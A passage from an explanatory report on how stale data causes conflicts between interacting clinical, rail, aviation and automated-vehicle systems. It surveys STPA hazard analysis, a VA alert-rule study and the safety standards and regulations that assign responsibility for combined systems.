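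| Source of data | Doctor's entry | Nightly copy of the clinic's list |

The pharmacist can see that the pharmacy's list is an older copy of the clinic's list, so it isn't independent evidence that the patient still takes omeprazole. Without the last two rows, she would know the systems disagreed but have little reason to prefer either. She should still confirm the change with the doctor or the patient, because the newest entry can also be wrong.

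The person deciding also needs enough time. A patient can usually wait ten minutes for a painkiller, but the Tupolev's crew over Überlingen had 36 seconds to choose between two orders. If there won't be time to check the facts, designers should set a rule in advance for which instruction takes precedence and train people to follow it.

The system also needs a safe default while it waits for an answer. The pharmacy's software could hold the naproxen order until the pharmacist decides. A robotaxi may need to do more than stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits from one that just pauses, perhaps in the middle of a junction. If a traffic signal is dark, a car could proceed as at a four-way stop when its sensors detect a safe gap, and otherwise pull over. At a stopped school bus, it could wait until its own cameras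 detect that the stop arms have folded away, and request a second opinion if a remote worker tells it to go sooner.

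## What do safety rules require of clinical systems that interact?

Most safety rules for clinical software apply to one product or one organisation. Conflicts caused by outdated data usually arise between products, often while each is working as designed. To prevent these conflicts, a rule or contract has to make someone responsible for looking for them in advance.

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Traditional methods divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that these methods miss accidents in which nothing fails. In their example, a car-rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry and the devices all worked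 as intended, but the ship's movement disabled the cars, which blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

The handbook's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a way to find unsafe commands and their causes. It describes a system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software. Each controller acts on something and receives feedback about the condition of what it controls. The controller's account of that condition is called its process model. A pharmacy program's medication list is part of its process model, and the list can become outdated when feedback arrives late.

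### STPA applied to a silent order check

In the omeprazole example, the pharmacy's software gave no warning about naproxen because it would not receive the update showing that omeprazole had been stopped until that night's transfer. An analyst could have found this problem beforehand in four steps.

The analyst begins by identifying the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here, the loss is serious injury to a patient, and the hazard is that a patient receives a drug that is unsafe with their current medications. An outdated medication list could cause this hazard, but Leveson and Thomas advise against naming causes at this stage, because analysts who start from one cause tend to overlook others.

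Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process and what feedback each controller gets. The pharmacy's software warns the pharmacist, who supplies or withholds the drug. News of a stopped drug goes from the doctor to the clinic's software, then to the pharmacy in the nightly transfer. The diagram shows that the pharmacy's software gets no news of stopped drugs during the day.

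The analyst then considers how each command could be unsafe. STPA has four categories, which the table applies to the pharmacy's warning.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No warning appears about naproxen, although the patient has stopped omeprazole |
| Given when it causes harm | A warning about a drug the patient no longer takes leads the pharmacist to withhold a necessary one |
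| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The warning appears after the patient has left with the naproxen |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The warning closes before the pharmacist has read it |

Finally, the analyst works out why each of these could happen. For the missing warning, the reasons include:

- The pharmacy's software receives the stop order but handles it wrongly, for example because its rule contains an old drug code.
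- The stop order has not reached the software, because it is waiting for the nightly transfer.
- The software generates a warning, but it never reaches the pharmacist's screen.

The result for the patient is the same if the pharmacist reads the warning but supplies the naproxen anyway, perhaps after dismissing dozens of needless warnings that day.

Each reason calls for a different remedy. If the stop order is waiting for the nightly transfer, the clinic could send it immediately, and the pharmacy's software could hold orders when no data has arrived over the connection for too long. Neither change would help if the rule contained an old code. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a formal process for writing these scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

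Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA found every scenario that traditional methods found, as well as others, at much lower cost. They are leading advocates of the method, so comparisons by independent researchers would be more convincing. STPA doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur. An analyst can rank scenarios by how severe the loss would be, but a hospital with limited money also needs to know which ones are common.

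### What MIT found at Veterans Affairs

In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (2025), Thomas, Kim and colleagues at MIT used STPA to examine the clinical decision support (CDS) in the VA's new EHR, where faulty medication data had already disrupted order checks. They interviewed experts and focused on the people who request, write and use alert rules.

VA had only three or four people to manage about 4,000 rules. The EHR vendor, Oracle, had supplied about a third of them. In some cases VA was several versions behind Oracle's latest release because Oracle did not reliably tell VA's team about new versions.

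The team could not edit the vendor's rules, so it wrote extra rules to adapt them to VA's needs. A later update from the vendor could break or conflict with these additions. Changes at VA, such as renaming an order or adopting a new set of codes, could also break the vendor's rules.

No one was responsible for most of the rules once they were in use, so no one had to notice when a clinical guideline changed. Many staff assumed the technical team was responsible, but its job was to build and repair rules, not to follow medical research. In a few specialties, such as pharmacy, expert users informally looked after their own rules. VA carefully recorded the reason for each rule when approving it, which many organisations fail to do, but it did not link that record to the working rule. Someone who suspected a rule was outdated therefore had no formal way to find out which guideline it came from.

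The technical team usually learned of a broken rule only when a clinician reported it. Detailed logs were deleted after 30 days, leaving only a simple record of which alerts had appeared. The team could not have detected a slow decline like that of Boston's amiodarone alert from 30 days of detailed logs.

The researchers also describe a rule that caused problems by keeping data up to date. It gave precedence to the latest measurement of a patient's weight, automatically replacing the one used to calculate drug doses. Staff on hospital wards valued this because doctors often forgot to enter a weight and VA did not allow nurses to enter it for them. But cancer specialists wanted the weight to stay fixed throughout a course of chemotherapy. If a primary care clinic weighed a chemotherapy patient, the rule changed the weight and the specialists had to review the treatment plan by hand.

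Several of the scenarios involve silent failures. The software might check each new drug against the patient's existing medicines but not against another drug in the same order. An overloaded server might skip checks without warning. Two rules might give contradictory advice, because staff mostly evaluated each rule when they created it and might not notice that it overlapped with an older one. A clinician who could not tell which rule was current might fall back on a familiar but outdated practice.

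Thomas and colleagues found no effective hazard analysis by Oracle or VA that would catch such problems, and apparently no government requirement for one. They recommend giving every rule an owner, keeping that role filled through staff turnover and reorganisations, and requiring a hazard analysis before clinical decision support goes into use.

The study is good evidence of how VA maintained its rules, but not of how often patients were harmed. Its scenarios are possibilities, many drawn from interviews, and the researchers don't claim to have found them all. The report also overstates one piece of supporting evidence by stating that 93% of chief medical information officers had experienced a CDS malfunction in the past year. In the survey by Wright and colleagues, that figure covers malfunctions at any time.

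### The 2026 follow-up

In *The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems* (2026), the same team, Thomas, Kim and colleagues, trace the missed updates to a gap between the two organisations. VA's team updated a vendor rule only after Oracle notified it, and nothing ensured that Oracle would. Oracle might never learn that an update had broken something at VA, and did not consider it its job to predict the effects on each customer. A VA staff member said of broken rules in general, "if nobody submits a ticket, we just don't know that."

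The EHR had generated 10 million alerts in the previous 30 days. Clinicians overrode 85.1% of them by one count and 92% by another. Neither figure measures how many alerts were useless. The software counts a click on "OK" as an override, even for alerts that only give information and have no other button. A handful of rules also accounted for much of the 85.1%, and several of those rules concerned business processes rather than clinical care.

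The presentation nevertheless treats 85% to 92% as the share of "nuisance" alerts, meaning those that are false or need no action. It compares this share with research in which people performed worse when more than about 10% of alerts were nuisances. That comparison is weak because clinicians sometimes override good alerts and VA had no one to calculate the rate for alerts that called for a clinical decision.

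The proposals for tracking outdated rules are more useful. Each rule would have a status: its guideline has changed and the rule needs an update, its guideline has not changed, or nobody knows. Software would also flag any rule affected by a change in the underlying data, such as a new drug code. Such a check could have caught the amiodarone fault in 2009, on the day the code changed. Thomas and colleagues suggest that clinical informaticists, who specialise in health data and software, could own the rules.

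### What device manufacturers must consider

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices (current edition 2019), requires manufacturers to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of the harm they could cause, reduce unacceptable risks and check whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Manufacturers must also keep collecting information after the device is on sale. The standard is voluntary, but regulators in the United States and Europe accept it as a way to meet legal requirements.

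The standard ranks the ways to reduce risk. A manufacturer should first try to make the design inherently safe, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. For the infusion pump that missed a drug library update while it was in a storeroom, the manufacturer could design the pump to check for a newer library before each use. An alarm when the library reaches a certain age would be less effective, and an instruction telling nurses to look up the library's date would be the weakest measure.

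ISO 14971 covers foreseeable misuse, and its companion guidance prompts manufacturers to consider other devices used with theirs. But each manufacturer assesses its own device. A pump manufacturer does not control when a hospital changes a dose limit in its prescribing software, and that software may not be a medical device.

### What hospitals must consider

Under IEC 80001-1, revised in 2021, organisations that connect medical devices or health software to their networks should manage risks to safety, effectiveness and security before, during and after the connection. A hospital is therefore responsible for the combined system, even though it made none of the parts. It needs information from the manufacturers to manage these risks well, and a hospital with hundreds of connected products may struggle to get it.

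England divides the work similarly. The National Health Service (NHS) has one standard for manufacturers of health software, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that use it, DCB0160. Both require a risk assessment, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must also keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The standards cover patient records and decision support, even when the software is not a medical device, so they apply to some systems that ISO 14971 does not cover.

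The current versions of the standards date from 2018, and their legal force is not entirely clear. NHS England's page for developers describes compliance as legally required, but the NHS England review says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty. A change in the law in July 2025 allows future standards to impose a duty to comply, and another in February 2026 allows that duty to cover software suppliers. Neither change has yet imposed a duty to comply with the 2018 versions.

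NHS England held 11 focus groups on the standards between January and July 2025. Every group wanted to keep mandatory risk management, and every group identified gaps, including complex interactions between systems and cooperation between organisations. A public consultation followed and closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

The omeprazole example shows both gaps. If the clinic and the pharmacy were in England, each could assess its own software and find that it worked. Each would record the nightly transfer as a connection to someone else's system. Unless they examined the transfer together, both might fail to ask what happens when a doctor stops a drug in the morning.

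### Standards for devices that exchange data

Two further sets of standards deal with the connection between systems. AAMI/UL 2800-1, an American standard first published in 2019, sets safety and security requirements for medical systems assembled from different manufacturers' products. It covers both making the individual products and combining them. For example, someone who connects an oxygen monitor to an opioid pump has to analyse the risks of the combined system, including what the pump should do if the readings stop.

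The ISO/IEEE 11073 family of standards defines the messages devices exchange. In its newer standards for bedside devices, a reading can carry the time of measurement and a label that marks it as valid or questionable. A device can also send the length of time its readings remain usable, which the receiver can use as a time-out. Version numbers let the receiver detect that it has missed a change. With this information, the opioid pump's permission to run could expire a fixed time after the patient's oxygen was measured.

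The messages make this possible, but a designer still has to program the pump to stop when a reading is too old. The family also mainly covers measurements and device settings, so a pharmacy wouldn't learn through it that a doctor had stopped omeprazole.

In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published guidance on devices that exchange data. It recommends that manufacturers define the purpose of each electronic connection and how timely the data must be, test the connection, and consider what happens when data arrives late or corrupted. It also recommends describing the connection in the device's labelling so that others can use it safely. The guidance is not binding, and it leaves each manufacturer responsible for its own side of the connection.

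### When US decision support is not a device

Many order checks in the United States fall outside device regulation altogether. A law passed in 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
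2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports the judgement of a health professional instead of replacing it.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation.

Software that meets all four conditions is exempt from FDA's device rules, and FDA's examples of software that can qualify include warnings about drug interactions and allergies. This may partly explain why MIT found no apparent duty at VA to carry out a hazard analysis.

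Software for urgent decisions does not qualify for exemption from device regulation, because a clinician would not have time to review its reasoning. The FDA cites automation bias, which it says increases under time pressure. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is therefore still regulated as a device.

The guidance focuses more on outdated medical knowledge than on outdated patient data. It recommends that developers keep the medical sources behind the software up to date and display them prominently. For example, software that warns about drug interactions should link directly to a trusted, current source. If the advice comes from a clinical guideline, clinicians should be able to find the guideline's date or version.

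FDA recommends telling the clinician when patient data are missing, corrupted or unexpected. The pharmacy's outdated entry for omeprazole was none of these. The guidance contains no general recommendation to show the age of patient data, although one of its examples, a program that uses a lung patient's daily step count, displays the date of measurement.

It also offers little protection when a check produces no warning, because clinicians can review the reasoning behind a recommendation only if one appears. To help in that case, the software would have to display a message such as "no interactions found, medication list last updated at 23:00 yesterday" even when it found no problem.

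FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 and 29 January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the first revision, explains that FDA softened its position on software that offers only one recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. The second revision keeps this policy. A single recommendation may be quicker to use, but it gives a clinician fewer clues that it depends on one old entry.

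### Planned changes to predictive models

A manufacturer that retrains a regulated predictive model may need FDA's permission for the new version. It can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the original device and, once FDA authorises the plan, make the changes it covers without a new application. Under FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, reissued in August 2025, the plan should describe the intended changes and the method for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

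An approved change plan makes it easier to replace an outdated model, but it covers only the manufacturer's own device. Suppose a hospital uses one company's model to predict kidney injury and another's to predict death. The first company retrains its model under an approved plan, and the new predictions change which patients doctors treat. The second model may become less accurate as a result, even though its manufacturer has changed nothing. Under FDA's guidance, the first company should consider how a change affects the rest of its device, but the second company's model is not part of that device.

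### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to describing the problem. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. The act's definition of AI generally excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The amiodarone alert would therefore probably not be covered, but a model that predicts sepsis could be.

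Article 15 of the act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. It lists backup systems and fail-safe plans as possible measures. For systems that keep learning after sale, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed into later inputs. This risk resembles that of a successful alert misleading the next model, but the provision would not clearly cover a hospital that replaces its model once a year.

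Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. The act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties do not ensure that overseers have an independent source of information.

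Article 72 requires the provider to monitor how its system performs after sale, including how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. A provider might therefore have to examine how its sepsis model interacts with another company's kidney model. It would have no equally explicit duty to examine an ordinary medication list that feeds old data to the sepsis model, although the broader resilience requirement could still apply.

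These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for AI in products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. If the EU adopts that change, the requirements would apply to devices mainly through their own sector's rules.

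### How the rules compare

The table compares the documents on four practical questions. "Not specifically" means a document has no explicit requirement, though a risk assessment might still lead to one.

| Document | Who answers for the combination? | Must the age of data be shown? | What happens when a partner changes? | Is human override required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Each manufacturer, for its own device | Not specifically | The manufacturer reviews new information about risks | Not specifically |
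| IEC 80001-1 | The organisation that runs the network | Not specifically | The organisation reassesses the risks | Not specifically |
| AAMI/UL 2800-1 | The product makers and whoever combines the products | Not specifically | Those responsible reassess the joint system | Not specifically |
| ISO/IEEE 11073 | Sets technical rules for devices, not overall responsibility | Messages can carry it, but the receiver's designer decides what to display | Version numbers can reveal a change in a device's data | Not specifically |
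| DCB0129 | The manufacturer, for its own product | Not specifically | The manufacturer assesses changes to its own product | Not specifically |
| DCB0160 | The organisation that uses the software | Not specifically | The organisation assesses changes to the software it uses | Not specifically |
| FDA guidance on interoperable devices | Each manufacturer, for its own connection | Recommends defining how timely data must be | Recommends designing for foreseeable connection faults | Not specifically |
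| FDA guidance on decision support | Does not assign responsibility | Recommends identifying medical sources, but not the age of all patient data | Recommends keeping medical sources up to date | The clinician must be able to review the advice independently |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | The manufacturer, for its own device | Not specifically | Covers only the manufacturer's own changes | Not specifically |
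| EU AI Act | The provider, with separate duties for the user organisation | Not specifically | Monitoring includes interactions with other AI systems where relevant | Yes, for high-risk systems |

Hospitals have the clearest responsibility for the safety of systems used together, under IEC 80001-1 and DCB0160. This arrangement works best when both systems are in one hospital, which can refuse a change until it has tested them together. It works less well between a clinic and an independent pharmacy, or between a hospital and a vendor that updates its software for all customers at once.

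A contract between the clinic and the pharmacy could fill some of these gaps. It could require stop orders to arrive within five minutes, each side to give 30 days' notice before changing a drug code, and both to repeat a set of test prescriptions after every update. Unlike VA's tests, these tests would need to follow a prescription to the screen where someone reads it.

The contract would also have to require the pharmacist's screen to show how old the medication list is, because a right to override warnings doesn't help when the computer gives no warning about naproxen.

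## What do safety standards require of transport systems that interact?

Rail has the most explicit rules on outdated messages. The European standard EN 50159 covers safety-related messages between pieces of railway equipment, such as the computer that sends a train its speed limits and the onboard equipment that enforces them. It assumes that the network cannot be fully trusted, so the equipment at each end has to detect bad messages itself.

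### Seven ways a rail message can go wrong

Lightning, a cabling mistake or an overloaded network can all disrupt a message. NEN (2010), the Dutch edition of EN 50159, reduces the resulting disruptions to seven basic errors, and the table gives an example of each. Designers must show that they have a defence against every error that could occur. They do this in a safety case, a documented demonstration that a product meets its safety requirements.

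| Error | Example | Possible defences |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A train receives an old permission to proceed a second time | Sequence number, timestamp |
| Deletion | An order to slow down never arrives | Sequence number |
| Insertion | A message for another train joins the stream | Sequence number, sender and receiver identifiers, feedback message, identification procedure |
| Re-sequencing | A new speed limit arrives before the one it replaces | Sequence number, timestamp |
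| Corruption | Interference changes 30 km/h to 80 | Safety code, cryptography |
| Delay | A permission arrives after the signaller has withdrawn it | Timestamp, time-out |
| Masquerade | An intruder's message appears to come from the control centre | Feedback message, identification procedure, cryptography |

A safety code is extra data, calculated from a message, that lets the receiver detect changes to the message. A feedback message is a reply to the sender, and an identification procedure is an exchange in which the two ends confirm their identities.

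Repetition, deletion, re-sequencing and delay can each leave the receiver with outdated data, and no single defence catches all four. If a control centre sends one message a second and a queue builds up gradually until each message is ten seconds late, the messages still arrive in order and about a second apart. Neither their sequence numbers nor a time-out that measures the gap between messages will reveal the delay. A timestamp will, if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. Alternatively, the receiver can acknowledge each message, and the sender can assume an error if the acknowledgement takes too long.

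The necessary defences depend on the network. A closed network has a known maximum number of connected devices, fixed characteristics and a negligible risk of intruders. It needs only a safety code, sequence numbers or timestamps, and identifiers if there are several senders or receivers. Anyone who plans to change its configuration must first review the effect on the safety case. The same rule would suit many of the hospital connections described earlier, where one side changed a code without telling the other.

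### What EN 50159 leaves open

A message can pass all these checks and still carry old content. EN 50159 defines a timestamp as the time of transmission. If a computer last checked a speed limit at 01:00 and sends it at noon, the message counts as new.

The standard deals with part of this problem. According to NEN, a safety case that relies on timestamps must justify the delay between originating the information and stamping it, and the delay between checking the stamp and using the information. But an engineer would probably calculate the first delay for software running normally, when it may be a fraction of a second. That figure would be wrong if the program supplying the content stopped, as it did on the Cambrian line.

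A companion standard, EN 50129, covers faults inside the equipment at either end. EN 50159 also does not protect against misuse by authorised senders, even when it is unintentional, so the safety case has to address it. For example, a signaller who enters the wrong speed limit still creates a message that is authentic, intact and on time.

iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *EN 50159:2026* (2026) gives 9 July 2026 as the publication date of a new edition but still lists it as not published. A January 2025 draft extends the rules to changes in existing systems, as far as reasonably practicable. It still defines a timestamp as the time of transmission, so it does not close this gap.

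### How aviation schedules its updates

Aviation prevents many conflicts by changing everyone's navigation data on the same day. Under ICAO rules, countries schedule significant planned changes to routes, beacons and landing procedures for common dates 28 days apart, such as 1 and 29 October 2026. The information should reach users at least 28 days before it takes effect, so that suppliers can prepare aircraft databases. Many flight computers hold two editions of the database, and the crew switches to the new one on the day it takes effect.

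The cycle works less well for unplanned changes. Suppose a supplier closes each edition 28 days before it takes effect, and a radio beacon fails permanently the day after the deadline. The beacon will stay in the databases for another 55 days, so a database can be officially current and still contain wrong data. Pilots learn of such changes from separate notices, which they have to compare with the database themselves.

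An aircraft with an expired navigation database may have different data from air traffic control. If the controller clears it to a new waypoint, the crew will not find the name in the flight computer and can ask for help, so this is an open conflict. If the waypoint has kept its name but moved five miles, the computer will accept the name and guide the aircraft to the old position. Some flight computers warn the crew when the database has expired, which is a simple form of time-out.

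A separate standard covers how companies process the data. The American organisation RTCA publishes it as DO-200B and its European counterpart EUROCAE as ED-76A. Each company in the chain must agree with its customer on the quality of data required, including accuracy, completeness, traceability and timeliness, and must show that its work preserves that quality. For example, a supplier that converts runway coordinates into the format of a particular flight computer has to show that the conversion did not alter them. The checks are stricter for data where an error would be more dangerous.

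The standard gives each company a defined duty to the next, and most users of road maps or medication lists can't rely on such a duty. However, if the original survey was wrong, careful processing will not correct it.

Road authorities could not easily copy the 28-day cycle. A city can have thousands of roadworks a year, and crews often change their plans because of weather or a burst pipe. Drivers also expect a repaired lane to open when it is ready.

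### Where the road standards draw the boundary

Five documents deal with the safety of automated vehicles. All are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and they differ in how much of the outside world a manufacturer has to consider.

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The manufacturer defines an "item", the system or systems that carry out a function such as emergency braking, and describes its boundary and its interfaces with other systems. The manufacturer then rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it.

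The standard lists faults in communication between parts of the software, including repetition, loss and delay, that closely resemble those in EN 50159. But a map that accurately records a road as it was last year has no fault of this kind. Other vehicles are also outside the item. A manufacturer and a supplier that develop an item together must agree in writing who does which safety work, but two car makers whose vehicles only meet on the road have no such agreement.

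ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The manufacturer has to look for such weaknesses and the conditions that expose them, reduce the risk, and keep watching for new problems after the vehicle is on sale. An annex gives guidance on maps and on messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment. The standard still covers only the function of a single vehicle, but outdated information from outside the vehicle now counts as a reason why that function may be inadequate.

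UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its scope is the widest of the five. The developer must write a safety case that covers the vehicle and what it depends on, including stored data, networks, roadside infrastructure and maintenance. The standard lists many topics that the safety case must address, and an independent assessor checks the result. UL 4600 sets no maximum age for maps, so the developer must propose a limit and defend it.

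ISO/TS 5083 (2025) gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving systems as a whole, and draws on the two other ISO standards. It covers the vehicle and its driving system, so map services and other traffic appear mainly as conditions the design must handle.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) has the narrowest scope. It adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI, such as a neural network that detects lane lines. It requires developers to specify what their training and test data must contain, check the data for gaps, and monitor whether road conditions no longer match the data. These requirements matter for networks that combine maps with sensor data, such as the Nuro model that learned to copy its map.

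European vehicle law also includes some outside systems in a manufacturer's application for approval. A European Commission (2021) draft of the rules for automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to document maps, positioning and functions outside the vehicle, such as a remote server. The rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allow an automated parking system to use the car park's markers and sensors. The manufacturer may apply for approval of the system, although someone else may maintain the equipment it relies on.

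### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes two versions of the rules. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which are expected to include EU members, Japan and South Korea. A Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada can each decide whether to use.

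The binding version is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) estimated that this would take about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent the draft, numbered 185, to the countries in the agreement. They have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. It could take effect at the end of January 2027.

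Both versions apply to systems that can do all the driving within defined conditions, including those that sometimes hand control back to a driver. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To do this, the manufacturer needs a safety case, an audited organisation for managing safety, and results from simulations, test tracks and real roads. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes regulatory documents, Japan's representative said the drafts rely more on these requirements and on monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks.

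In-service monitoring requires the manufacturer to track how its vehicles perform on the road after approval and to report significant safety events to the authorities. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data. For a fleet with outdated maps, the value of this monitoring depends on what the manufacturer measures. If a car detects that a lane has moved, slows down and continues safely, there may be no event to report, even though a hundred such cases in one week would be a useful warning that the map is outdated.

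A European Commission paper for an October 2026 meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, considers early-warning indicators of this kind. The study used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test whether simple measurements could distinguish crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and estimated time to a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A count of disagreements between maps and cameras could also serve as an early indicator, but the study did not test this.

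Regulators are still working out how to apply the rules. *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a draft from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, explains what the requirements mean and what evidence would meet them. A British paper for the October meeting suggests considering new requirements for how a vehicle should perform when expected remote help does not arrive. The first version therefore does not seem to fully cover what happened in the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars had to wait for remote workers.

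The United States had no federal safety rule in force for automated driving systems as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In July, NHTSA began collecting comments for an update to its voluntary guidance. Possible topics include roadworks, remote assistance and safety cases.

### A lane that moved yesterday

Suppose a road crew repainted three lanes as two yesterday afternoon. At 08:00 today a driverless car arrives with last month's map. Its computers and cameras work, but nobody has told the map supplier about the change. The table applies each document to this case.

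| Document | Does it cover the case? | Evidence expected from the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Only if a fault contributed, such as an update that failed to install | Tests showing that the car detects failed or corrupted updates |
| ISO 21448 | Yes, because the map is inadequate without being faulty | Analysis and tests of roads that differ from the map |
| UL 4600 | Yes, including how the map is supplied | An independently assessed argument that the car can cope with old map data |
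| ISO/TS 5083 | Yes, as part of the whole driving system | Tests showing that the car can continue safely or reach a safe state |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | If an AI component detects the lanes or combines them with the map | Training and test data that include changed roads |
| UN regulation | In general terms, once it is in force | A safety case, an audit and monitoring in service |

Each document makes the manufacturer or developer responsible for acting, but none obliges the road crew to report the new layout. The EU has separate rules on sharing digital road data, but a road can still change before every map is updated. The manufacturer could sign a contract that requires its map supplier to deliver every known change within 24 hours, but at 08:00 the supplier does not know about the new layout.

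The car therefore has to cope with the old map by itself. It cannot rely on detecting the change, because even the best detector in the tests on Argo AI's recordings missed more than a quarter of real changes. To make a convincing safety case, the manufacturer would have to show that the car still follows the painted lines when its software has not classified the map as outdated.

After the first car detects the new layout, the manufacturer also has to decide whether to send a correction to the rest of its fleet within minutes or wait for a second car to confirm the change. A competitor's car may arrive ten minutes later with the same outdated map. None of the six documents clearly requires the manufacturer to warn the competitor.

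### Trucks that exchange assurance cases

An assurance case, most commonly a safety case, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. People normally write and read these documents before a product goes on sale. This does not work when products from different companies connect for the first time on the road, as trucks do if they form a platoon. Trucks in a platoon drive close behind one another to save fuel, and exchange radio messages so that they can brake almost together.

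Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, and their European partners have proposed putting the key parts of an assurance case into a form that vehicles can exchange and check. They call one version a conditional safety certificate and a broader one a digital dependability identity. A platoon could use them as follows:

1. Before a truck goes on sale, its engineers work out what it can guarantee and under which conditions. For example, it can follow safely at 13 metres if the truck ahead never brakes harder than a stated limit and its messages arrive within 0.1 seconds.
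2. When two trucks meet, they exchange these guarantees and conditions.
3. Software in the following truck checks whether the leader's guarantees satisfy its own conditions.
4. The software keeps checking while they drive. If messages start to arrive late, the truck switches to a guarantee with a longer gap.

A simplified calculation shows where the 13 metres could come from. If both trucks travel at speed v, the follower needs a gap of at least

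v × t + (v²/2) × (1/f − 1/l)

where t is the delay before the follower brakes, f is how hard the follower can brake and l is how hard the leader can brake. The first term is the distance that the follower covers before it reacts. The second is its extra stopping distance if its brakes are weaker. The table assumes a speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and a leader that can slow by 6 metres per second every second.

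| Delay | Follower's braking | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 5 m/s² | 12.9 m |
| 0.3 seconds | 5 m/s² | 17.9 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 4 m/s² | 28.5 m |

The follower can measure a longer delay and drop back. The case in the last row is more dangerous. Suppose the truck's certificate lists braking of 5 m/s², which was correct when a mechanic last tested the brakes, but they have since worn and can now deliver only 4 m/s². The software will approve a gap of 13 metres when the truck needs more than twice that. The certificate is out of date, and checking it more often will not help unless someone measures the brakes again. A digital signature would prove who issued the certificate, but not that it still describes the truck.

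Certificates must also use shared definitions. If one company measures braking on a dry road with an empty truck and another on a wet road with a full one, the same number means different things. Even with shared definitions, the software can check only the conditions that engineers thought to include. For example, a row of trucks 13 metres apart can block a car that is trying to join the motorway, even though every truck meets its neighbours' conditions.

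Published work on exchanged assurance cases consists mainly of models, prototypes and demonstrations in research projects. There appears to be no documented use by commercial vehicles in ordinary traffic. Platooning has also struggled commercially. Daimler's truck division, for example, saw no business case for it in 2019. When European truck makers demonstrated a platoon of different brands in 2021, they used a specification they had agreed beforehand. A shared specification is easier to assess than certificates that trucks compare on the road, but it works only for companies that have agreed to it.

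### Who is responsible for the combination?

Engineers use the term "system of systems" for a group of independently run systems that interact. Adler, Elberzhager and Balduf (2024), in *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems*, list its usual features: the parts can operate alone, different owners manage and update them on their own schedules, and their interaction produces behaviour that no part has by itself. The researchers took part in a project in which 38 experts reviewed the literature and held interviews and workshops with people from several industries. Owners developed their systems to meet their own needs, which did not match the goals of the whole, and non-technical problems like this were often the first major obstacles. The paper is about sustainability, so it offers only indirect evidence on safety, but the same incentives apply to a company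 that could spend money on sending warnings to a competitor's cars.

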